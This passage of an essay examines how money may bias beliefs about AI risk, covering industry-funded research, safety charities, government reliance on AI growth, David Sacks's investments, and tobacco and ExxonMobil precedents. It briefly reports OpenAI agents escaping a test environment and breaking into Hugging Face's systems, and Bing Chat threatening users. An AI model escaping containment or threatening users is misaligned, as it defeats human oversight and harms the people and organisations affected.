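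Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's research programme, which steered scientists away from the dangers of smoking. They don't accuse technology companies of the same intent. They think money can shape research without anyone planning it, because professors who need grants drift towards questions that funders like. They also admit that the analogy is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to trace a harm to an algorithm than to a cigarette. Another difference is that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their internal files, while critics of AI companies have only a few leaks, such as documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".

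Google itself has cited a funder's interests as a reason to question research. When a group called Campaign for Accountability published work critical of the company, Google objected that Oracle, a competitor, was paying for it.

The 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* is the clearest case of an undisclosed interest. Its seventeen authors argued that evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and World Labs. After publication, the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the people or the affiliations.

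Readers had a right to know about the affiliations, and Casper and colleagues are probably right that a policymaker who knew would have read the article differently. But the other twelve signatories apparently had no such ties, so people also reach this view without a company to protect. The affiliations are a reason to check the argument more carefully.

None of this work measures whether company money makes AI researchers more optimistic. Companies may fund people who already agree with them. A better test, proposed by Bosten and Kleinberg, would compare the same researchers' papers before and after they join a company.

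### Safety organisations that expect AI money

Many organisations that study AI's dangers are non-profits, and they may soon depend on donations from people who got rich from AI. Anthropic's co-founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving, long the largest funder of AI safety, has directed about $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of equity.

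Some of those donors could fund the people who check their employer's work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has observed that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do these reviews. Suppose such a non-profit gets $10 million a year in donated Anthropic shares. It owns no stake in the company, but if its report lowers the share price by 10%, the same number of shares will bring in $1 million less the next year, even if no donor takes offence.

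Organisations that test or track AI differ on whether to take money from AI companies. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts company money, and its *Support us* page lists paid work for xAI and Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

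Much of the money passes through intermediaries, which a policy on direct donations doesn't cover. TNW, a technology news site, reports that a funding projection by Coefficient depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Coefficient's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved that stake to a non-profit so they wouldn't profit from it personally.

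*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that donations from Anthropic's staff will be similar enough to decide which safety groups grow, even if nobody intends it. The staff share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest. The post also lists forces that could counteract this, such as government funding and employees who might fund criticism of their own company. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says the predicted effect is already here, and accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. As a disappointed applicant she may be biased, but her accusation could still be true.

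Despite the prospect of this money, several prominent safety researchers publicly broke with Anthropic in the months before the listing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". These critics may never have expected a donation, however.

Safety groups have a reason to be pessimistic, because their donors are unlikely to want to hear that there is no danger. But these donors may prefer to hear that the danger is real and that research, testing and a responsible company can manage it. Any bias would therefore probably favour optimism about alignment and about Anthropic, and count against groups that want Anthropic to stop.

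### What ties to industry are good for

Many researchers would reply that someone with no connection to an AI company often doesn't know enough to judge it. Barnes, in a fundraising post for METR, writes that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to stay close to the research. University researchers work with companies partly to get data and computing power that they couldn't otherwise afford. Even Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies give access to systems they treat as trade secrets. In medicine, the industry's trials were better blinded than other trials.

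People with ties to the AI industry can have access that outsiders lack, so a tie alone is not enough reason to ignore someone. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. An outsider with no contacts at the company could not have had that access.

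But access can bias people too. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that stock analysts slanted their forecasts to please a company's managers, who then gave them better private information. The bias did not depend on whether the analyst's employer had an investment-banking business to protect, and it was stronger where earnings were hard to predict. An evaluator who takes no money from AI companies still depends on them for future access. Abdalla and Abdalla propose that the law require companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics, who could then learn what insiders know without staying on good terms with the companies.

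## Why governments have a stake in AI optimism

Only governments could pass such a law, and they gain from AI too. A treasury secretary who owns no AI shares still wants the economy to grow, and much of recent American growth seems to come from AI.

### What depends on AI spending

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at a 12.7% rate and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Housing, by contrast, has shrunk in six of the last seven quarters, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). In January, Adrian and Gourinchas (2026) of the International Monetary Fund found in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* that investment in information technology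 had reached its largest share of US output since 2001.

Voters feel some of this through construction jobs. The economist Dean Baker writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. If companies suddenly stopped building data centres, those workers would have few other sites to go to, at least at first.

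Baker also thinks rising share prices explain much of the growth in consumer spending. Economists usually assume that people spend a few cents of each extra dollar of wealth. If American households gained $5 trillion and spent 3 cents of each dollar, they would spend $150 billion more a year, or about half a percent of GDP. A crash would reduce spending in the same way.

Share prices also affect tax receipts, because the law taxes employees' restricted stock units (RSUs) as wages, based on their value when the shares arrive. At $126 a share, the RSUs that Anthropic's staff held at the listing are worth about $129 billion. California's top income tax rate is 13.3%, so the state could collect up to $17 billion from them over the years, minus the tax on RSUs held by employees who live elsewhere. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore cost California up to $1.7 billion.

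Public pension funds also make governments depend on AI companies' share prices, though the effect is slower. They owe retired teachers and police officers a fixed income, and taxpayers usually make up any shortfall. Suppose a state's fund holds $15 billion of shares in companies whose profits depend on AI. If those shares halve in value, the state has to find another $7.5 billion.

The federal government may also become a shareholder. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that President Trump spoke warmly in June of a public "partnership" in AI companies. By the following month, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that stake would be worth $25 billion. A government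 that owned it would lose money whenever its regulators hurt the company.

AI spending also has costs for governments. A Federal Reserve study found that AI-related imports add $200 billion to the trade deficit, which Trump has tried to shrink (reported in Bove, 2026, *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*). Long-term interest rates have also risen about one percentage point in the past year, and many economists blame AI for most of that rise, though Baker isn't sure they are right. If they are, a slower build-out would lower the government's borrowing costs.

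### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI accounts for, largely because the United States imports most of the equipment. GDP measures only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $90 million of that pays for parts from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $90 million for imports. The purchase therefore adds $10 million to GDP, and an estimate based on investment alone would be ten times too high.

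Subtracting imports greatly lowers estimates of AI's contribution to growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board calculated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That figure apparently already subtracts imports. Net imports of computers and parts alone took away 0.45 points, and adding them back would raise AI's share to 56%. For the third quarter, Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), found that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. His calculation leaves out data-centre buildings and power stations, which Americans mostly build themselves.

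Economists also have to decide which spending is AI spending. A hospital's new payroll software counts as software investment but may have nothing to do with AI. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, tries several definitions and admits that he probably gives AI too much credit by counting all the growth in trade in computer services. Some estimates also sound bigger because they give AI's share of growth instead of its contribution in percentage points. When the economy is growing slowly, a modest contribution can be nearly all of the growth.

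Gizmodo collected three estimates for 2025 that show how much estimates of AI investment's contribution to U.S. growth vary. Among other estimates, the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics gives one of the lowest, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports one of the highest, from the investment company Apollo.

| Estimate by | Period | AI's contribution to US growth |
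|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | Third quarter of 2025 | 39% of growth |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | All of 2025 | "Basically zero" |
| Federal Reserve Board economists | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 percentage points |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | Not stated | About 0.2 percentage points |
| Torsten Slok, Apollo | Recent growth, as of November 2026 | About 1.3 percentage points |

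Joseph Briggs, a colleague of Hatzius, said the idea of AI carrying the economy was so intuitive that people may not have examined it closely. Politically, officials' beliefs about this may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. A president who thinks AI is holding up the economy has a reason to protect AI even if Hatzius is right.

### What a state wants and what an official wants

A state has an interest in growth, but it would also have to deal with any disaster, and it will still exist in thirty years. It would therefore do best with growth and an accurate idea of the danger, rather than false reassurance.

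Officials have shorter horizons. A politician who wants to win the next election gains from data centres built this year, while someone else would probably have to deal with a catastrophe in 2035. But a candidate could also win votes by promising to restrain AI, since many of Trump's own supporters dislike it, according to the headline of Lichtenberg's article.

An official may also own shares in AI companies, or expect to work for people who do. This interest can conflict with the other two, since a portfolio can do well while voters and the wider economy do badly.

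Some officials have openly tied AI policy to growth. In late 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote of the surge in AI investment that "A reversal would risk recession" and that the country couldn't afford to go backwards, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Weeks earlier he had promised no federal bailout for AI. In his remark about recession, Sacks was arguing that slowing down would hurt the economy, and someone who thought AI very dangerous could agree. Trump responded to the third-quarter figures by saying the country was doing "unbelievably well". Six weeks earlier he had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", but nothing on record connects the two remarks.

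### David Sacks's investments

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and kept working there while he advised the president. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a category for temporary advisers. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025) notes that these employees have looser ethics rules because they are supposed to work for the government no more than 130 days a year.

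*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's financial disclosures, held directly or through his venture firm, Craft. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. The White House had labelled only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware, although 41 of the companies had AI in their names. Part of the gap comes from how an AI company is defined. The White House said that many of the software companies didn't yet use AI in any material way but probably would.

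Federal law normally bars officials from decisions that affect their own investments, but the White House gave Sacks two waivers. The waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his AI and crypto assets, including stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that the rest was "not so substantial" as to influence him. The crypto waiver put his remaining stakes in private crypto companies below 3.8% of his investments, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. For someone with $1 billion invested, that could be nearly $38 million. His filings don't give the value of the AI stakes he kept or when he sold the others.

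Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments to take the job, that this had cost him a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the arrangement. He may well have lost money by selling, since AI companies have mostly become more valuable, but that doesn't tell us how much he could gain from what he kept. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reports that Trump fired the ethics office's director a month before the crypto waiver, which makes the office's approval less reassuring.

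Sacks resigned from the post in March 2026. He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project, a critical watchdog, counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments (*AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, 2026). Sacks still has direct access to Trump, according to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Trump has since given the adviser's job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who will lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

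It is hard to tell whether Sacks's investments shaped his views on AI. In September 2026 he told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), an optimistic view of the risk of catastrophe. By then he had left the White House and, by his own account, sold hundreds of millions of dollars of technology investments, so those stakes can't explain that view. The hundreds of stakes he and Craft kept might explain it, or he may have thought this all along.

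Not all his opinions suit the industry, either. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather make companies liable for harm than make them seek approval. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview, reports that he called independent safety audits a good idea and complained that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly. With 449 investments to choose from, a critic can find a financial motive for almost any opinion, so finding one is poor evidence of where the opinion came from. A cynic could explain even the duopoly complaint this way, because start-ups that buy AI from OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit if those two companies were weaker.

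### AI money in the 2026 elections

Election spending by AI companies and investors also gave politicians who own no AI shares a reason to care about the industry. Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it opposes strict state laws on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored such a law. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. Basu reports that Sacks gave his blessing to a separate operation, with more than $100 million, to support Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules.

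On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. These sums cover only the early part of the campaign, but at that stage the opponents of regulation had far more to spend. Anthropic's gift shows that a company with an enormous stake in AI may still fund efforts to increase regulation, though its critics suspect it of wanting rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

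Campaign money gives politicians a reason to vote or speak in a certain way, but much less reason to think that way, because donors can't see what politicians believe.

### Regulation and the race with China

Economic dependence on AI does not seem to have made everyone in Congress complacent about it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff is a senator for California, the state whose tax receipts depend most on AI. None of the three proposals is law, and only one has a Republican backer, so they are better evidence about some legislators than about the government.

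Basu writes that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed White House officials enough in May for them to consider checking models before release. Trump then weakened a plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders objected. The economy depended on AI as much in May as in April, so the officials' brief alarm suggests that new evidence can still change their minds.

European regulators have gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because both companies are American and Europe has less to lose if they do badly. Strictness toward them is what we would expect if governments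 are lenient with the companies they depend on. The counter-evidence would be stronger if the Commission were equally strict with Mistral, the French AI company.

Rivalry with China may explain American policy even if officials aren't biased about AI's risks. Sacks puts the US lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If that is right and Chinese companies didn't wait, a 90-day review of each new model could use up a third to half of the lead. An official could think AI quite likely to be catastrophic and still oppose the review, because a catastrophe caused by Chinese AI would be no better. This argument is the national version of the belief that one's own company makes the outcome better, and it is convenient in the same way.

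The rivalry explanation fits chip policy less well. Sacks helped persuade Trump in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell chips to China, arguing that the ban sent customers to its Chinese competitor Huawei. The argument has some merit, but most people who worried mainly about China's progress in AI had wanted to keep the ban. Economic growth and Nvidia's sales explain the decision at least as well as rivalry does.

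### Official reassurance before 2008

American officials had a similar stake in housing before the financial crisis. Construction employed millions of people, and homeowners borrowed against rising house prices to pay for other things. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) seemed "likely to be contained". That trouble led to the worst recession since the 1930s. Baker, who had no such position to protect, had been warning of a housing bubble since 2002.

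Bernanke probably believed his public reassurances, rather than hiding fears of a crash to avoid starting a panic. The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its private meetings after five years, and those from 2007 show that he was reassuring there too. As late as December, he told his colleagues that he didn't expect big financial institutions to become insolvent. The country's dependence on housing may have helped him believe this, but he also had a more ordinary reason for his mistake, which was that American house prices hadn't fallen sharply nationwide since the Depression.

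No study seems to have tested whether officials' beliefs about AI's risks change as their economies come to depend on it. The nearest evidence is from research on budgets, in which the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with outcomes. He found that governments tended to overestimate growth, especially during booms and when forecasting several years ahead. Both conditions apply to AI now. But published forecasts may not reflect what officials believe, because a finance ministry that wants to spend more has good reason to publish an optimistic forecast it doesn't believe. Transcripts of the Federal Reserve's 2026 meetings, due in 2032, should show what its officials privately thought of the AI boom, though probably not of the chance of catastrophe.

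## What tobacco companies knew and what they said

Lawsuits have already forced cigarette makers to hand over their files. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million documents that tobacco companies wrote about their research, advertising and politics. Readers can compare what executives told the public with what they told each other, and begin to work out which of their public claims they believed.

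### The Frank Statement

The evidence against cigarettes was public from the start, and in 1953 the companies knew little beyond what medical journals had published. That year Time's *Beyond Any Doubt* reported that Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham had produced cancer in mice with tobacco tar, and that the lung cancer death rate among American men had quadrupled in twenty years. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the published research for his employer that February and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

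In December the heads of the leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They jointly hired a public relations firm and agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's, according to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the government's later case against the industry. In a planning memo, the firm ruled out any claim that a filter or a longer butt made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what." Advertising a safer cigarette would have meant admitting that cigarettes were dangerous.

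On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, that cigarettes were not harmful to health, and that scientists needed to do more research.

The first of these claims was defensible at the time. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the trial judgment in the government's case, found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The claim that cigarettes were not injurious went much further, and the evidence available in 1954 did not justify it. Judge Kessler also found that before 1964 the companies recognised the growing evidence in private while jointly denying it in public. They kept to this position for more than forty years, and doubt that might have seemed honest in 1954 became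 less believable with every new study.

### Private remarks in the 1960s

Some of the most revealing memos came from employees who disliked the public position. SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* quotes Alan Rodgman of R.J. Reynolds, who saw a contradiction between pleading "not proven", which implied that the company's product didn't cause cancer, and withholding data about cigarette smoke because publication might hurt its business. If the company's plea was sincere, it should have expected the data to help.

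Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo in July 1963 about the Surgeon General's coming report. In the excerpts in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, he states that nicotine is addictive and that the company is therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), a JAMA study, found that employees of Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco researched and discussed nicotine's effects for 22 years.

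Yeaman was less certain about cancer. In the passage that Frontline's editors read as an admission that cigarettes cause it, he was imagining the charges the Surgeon General's committee would make, and he added that the company challenged them. Elsewhere he wrote that one would hope to prove smoke harmless, but the odds were "greatly against success". He seems to have thought that cigarettes probably contributed to cancer and that a better filter might solve the problem.

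Yeaman also wanted the industry to pay for a huge research programme and print a mild warning on its packs, partly because the warning would help it win lawsuits. Until the industry did the research, he opposed giving smokers assurances unsupported by the evidence. His salary depended on cigarettes as much as anyone's, but that doesn't seem to have stopped him from understanding the problem, though it may have affected what he wanted to do about it.

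### "Doubt is our product"

The best-known sentence in the archive, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal to add defensive text to cigarette advertisements. The unnamed author argued that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Critics usually quote the sentence as a confession, but the passage in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* goes on to describe the controversy as an opportunity "to put across the real facts about smoking and health." The author may have meant that cynically, or may have shared the doubts he planned to spread and thought the public really had been misled.

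Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces a confidential memo from December of the same year. Its author had met a Reynolds scientist who described giving rats emphysema, a disease that destroys the lungs, by exposing them to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes.

In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described the strategy of the previous twenty years to the institute's president. According to SourceWatch, he called it a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". That comes close to paltering, which means misleading people without lying.

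Executives often went further than Panzer described and contradicted what their own staff had written or told them. Most of the examples below come from the appeal ruling.

| Subject | Inside the company | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | In 1969 Philip Morris's head of research gave its president information about the effects of smoking | In 1971 the president denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants |
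| Cancer-causing chemicals | Reynolds scientists called their presence in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later Reynolds advertised the link between smoking and disease as "an open controversy" |
| Low-tar cigarettes | In 1978 a British American Tobacco memo noted that most habitual smokers compensate for a weaker brand, and so take in more tar than its label suggests | Companies promoted low-tar brands as less harmful |
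| Nicotine | In 1991 Reynolds researchers wrote "We are basically in the nicotine business" | In 1994 Reynolds's chairman told Congress that nicotine does not meet "the classic definitions of addiction" |

The first pair is the most damaging, because the man who made the statement had received the information himself. The nicotine pair is the weakest, since a coffee company could say it was in the caffeine business without thinking its customers were addicts.

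### The 1994 testimony

On 14 April 1994, seven tobacco executives testified before a House subcommittee. The Washington Post Magazine (1999) reports that each said, with small variations, "I believe nicotine is not addictive." Many viewers thought they were lying.

Because each executive was testifying about what he believed, neither a laboratory report on nicotine nor a memo written by someone else could show whether he was lying. Multinational Monitor reported that the Justice Department had convened a grand jury to investigate whether the executives had lied about their beliefs. Prosecutors never charged any of them with perjury.

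An executive who wanted to believe his own testimony could find arguments for it. The Surgeon General's 1964 report had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and a later report didn't change that until 1988. The executives also pointed out that people quit. In the Los Angeles Times' *Conclusive Evidence That Tobacco Causes Revenue*, the drug expert Mark Kleiman replied that 17 million people had given up cocaine, even though it is addictive.

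The appeal judges later decided that the word "addiction" was not too vague for a denial to be false. In a passage reproduced in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, they noted that company representatives had denied that nicotine caused "addiction or dependence", so a narrow definition of addiction couldn't justify the denials. That makes the statements misleading, but an executive might still have found the narrow definition convincing because he needed it. The Los Angeles Times columnist thought something like this had happened, writing that "money leads to convenient rationalization", though nobody at the hearing could test whether it had.

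### The 2006 judgment

The government sued the industry in 1999 under a racketeering law written to combat organised crime. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In her 1,742-page opinion, she wrote that the evidence against the companies was "overwhelming", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

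She found that they had suppressed research and lied about the harm from smoking and secondhand smoke, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, low-tar cigarettes and marketing to young people. She rejected the accusation that the companies had deliberately avoided selling safer designs, because the government hadn't proved it.

The appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009, but the companies kept fighting over the corrections she had ordered them to publish. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict* gives November 2018 as the deadline to start putting the corrections on cigarette packs. Shops had to start displaying them in the summer of 2023, nearly seventy years after the Frank Statement.

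### What individual executives believed

To find a company guilty of fraud, a court has to find an intention to deceive, and only people have intentions. The companies argued that Kessler had added together what different employees knew and treated the total as a corporate intention. Suppose a chemist at a company knows that smoke from its cigarettes contains a certain compound, and a biologist there knows that the compound causes tumours. If nobody at the company has put the two findings together, a spokesman who denies that its cigarettes cause tumours isn't lying, even though the findings in its files together imply that they do.

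The appeal judges were doubtful about "collective intent" too. They upheld the judgment because Kessler had also found that senior executives knew their statements were false. She inferred this for most executives from their position, because the research was well known in the company and a chief executive or head of research could reasonably be expected to know about it. The judges allowed the inference even where a memo "may or may not have gone directly to the executive" who made the statement. They added that the executives had shown at least reckless disregard for the truth, which is enough for fraud.

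This is a sensible rule for a court, but it doesn't establish what each executive believed. An executive who avoided reading the reports so he could keep thinking well of his product would be guilty of reckless disregard, but might never have felt that he was lying. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked the Supreme Court whether a company could have intended fraud without evidence that any particular person in it did. The Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

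The best evidence that executives knew smoking caused disease comes from William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years. He testified that he never met a scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they didn't question it and talked about how the company should respond. The company had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which suggests its managers didn't think the existing ones were safe. Farone was a government witness, but Kessler found him credible, and his account fits the company's memos.

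There is also some evidence, though thinner, that tobacco executives believed their own denials. In 1993 the Miami lawyer Stanley Rosenblatt questioned several of them under oath, and the Roanoke Times published excerpts. None of them backed down, even when he reminded them that 50,000 studies had linked smoking to illness. One burst into tears when Rosenblatt compared his denials to Holocaust denial. A liar might cry from shame or exhaustion, but a man who thought he was honest might also cry at that comparison.

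The journalist Philip Hilts tried to explain the executives' psychology in *Smokescreen*, a history of the industry. He drew on *The Nazi Doctors*, in which Robert Jay Lifton argued that physicians at Auschwitz developed a second self for their work there. *The Runaway Jury by John Grisham*, a New Republic review that also discusses Hilts, treats the comparison as a sign of how intemperate the anti-smoking movement had become. Lifton's idea might still describe someone who accepts the research in a planning meeting and doubts it when a reporter calls. But this is Hilts's interpretation, and other explanations fit the same behaviour.

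An employee can also read the research and not accept it. Yeaman listed the objections the industry could make to the Surgeon General's report, including its reliance on statistics and its lack of clinical evidence. A salesman who heard those objections for twenty years, smoked a pack a day and knew several healthy old smokers might well have found them persuasive. The archive would contain little evidence of his doubts about the research, because people seldom write memos to say they agree with their employer.

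The surviving documents are a biased sample in other ways. Lawyers suing the companies searched for the most damaging sentences, so the famous ones probably make the discussion of the dangers look more open than it was. But some of the worst evidence may be gone. The Justice Department notes that eleven senior people at Philip Morris broke a court order to preserve documents, and that the company had to pay $2.75 million.

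Tobacco companies' public statements followed their legal and commercial needs. While they were fighting regulation, they said that nobody had proved smoking dangerous. When dying smokers sued them, they changed their position. The historian Robert Proctor, in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), describes their later defence as a claim that everyone had always known cigarettes were bad, so smokers had only themselves to blame. Liggett, a smaller cigarette maker with much the same scientific evidence as its rivals, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and helped the authorities in their cases against the other companies.

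The record is much weaker evidence that money distorts private belief. If anything, the company scientists count against Upton Sinclair's remark about salaries and understanding. Their salaries depended on cigarettes, yet most of those whose views are on record understood the danger. This may be because they worked with the evidence every day, while executives could avoid it.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

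The oil company ExxonMobil is a similar case, and in one way a closer parallel to AI, because its scientists were forecasting a danger that lay mostly in the future. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared the global-warming projections that the company's scientists had made or reported since the late 1970s with the temperatures that followed. Most proved accurate, and they were about as good as those of independent academics. Yet for years the company's leaders told the public that climate models were too uncertain to rely on.

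Being paid by an oil company evidently didn't make these scientists too optimistic about warming, at least in their technical work. As with tobacco, what the company said in public differed from what its scientists wrote. But ExxonMobil kept its scientists' work less secret than the tobacco companies did, and some of it appeared in academic journals. An executive who called the models uncertain was also partly right, since every projection had a margin of error, and he could have believed that the margin was a good reason to wait. The accuracy of the projections shows that better information was available to him, but not how he weighed it.

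### How well the comparison fits AI

Casper and colleagues argue that companies delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by insisting that the science wasn't ready, and they think some opponents of AI regulation are repeating this strategy. They print three similar-sounding quotations without labels and invite readers to guess the source of each. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

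But people also call for more research when they are honestly unsure. The tobacco companies' calls were dishonest because their own scientists had largely answered the question. Anyone making the same accusation against an AI company needs evidence, beyond similar wording, that its staff privately thought a risk was much worse than its leaders told the public.

Such evidence is harder to find at AI companies for two reasons. First, several of them publish warnings that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, which no cigarette maker did in the 1950s. Second, the catastrophe hasn't happened. By 1964 researchers could count the deaths of smokers, and a tobacco executive could look up the results. No one has a comparable figure for the chance of losing control of superintelligence, so an AI company's files could contain at most test results, reports of near misses and employees' private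 estimates.

The comparison therefore works better for products that people already use. If a chatbot makes some of its users ill, the company that runs it may have the only records that could prove it, much as the tobacco companies knew more than regulators did about how people smoked low-tar cigarettes. Casper and colleagues describe a mild example from February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical decisions that had led to it, which left outside researchers with less to learn from. The company didn't deny what had happened, so this case is closer to the withholding that worried Rodgman than to the Frank Statement.

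Insiders and outsiders are both guessing about catastrophic risk from AI, although insiders have better information about the newest systems. AI companies therefore have fewer established facts to hide than tobacco companies did, and their staff can more easily believe what suits them. If Kunda is right that wishes influence people most where the evidence is thin, sincere self-deception is more likely in AI than it was in tobacco after 1964. Better cases for studying it would be those where insiders risked their own lives or savings on a product that turned out to be dangerous, since people rarely do that for something they privately think will fail.

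## Insiders who trusted their own risky products

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street bought home loans, bundled them and sold investors a share of the repayments, a business called securitisation. After the crash, many people assumed that the managers who ran it had seen the collapse in house prices coming and carried on for the bonuses. If so, they acted like the tobacco executives who denied dangers their own scientists had described. The managers' own home purchases help test this assumption, because a manager who expected a crash might keep securitising loans for the bonus but would have no reason to buy himself a bigger house just before prices fell.

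### The mortgage managers' own houses

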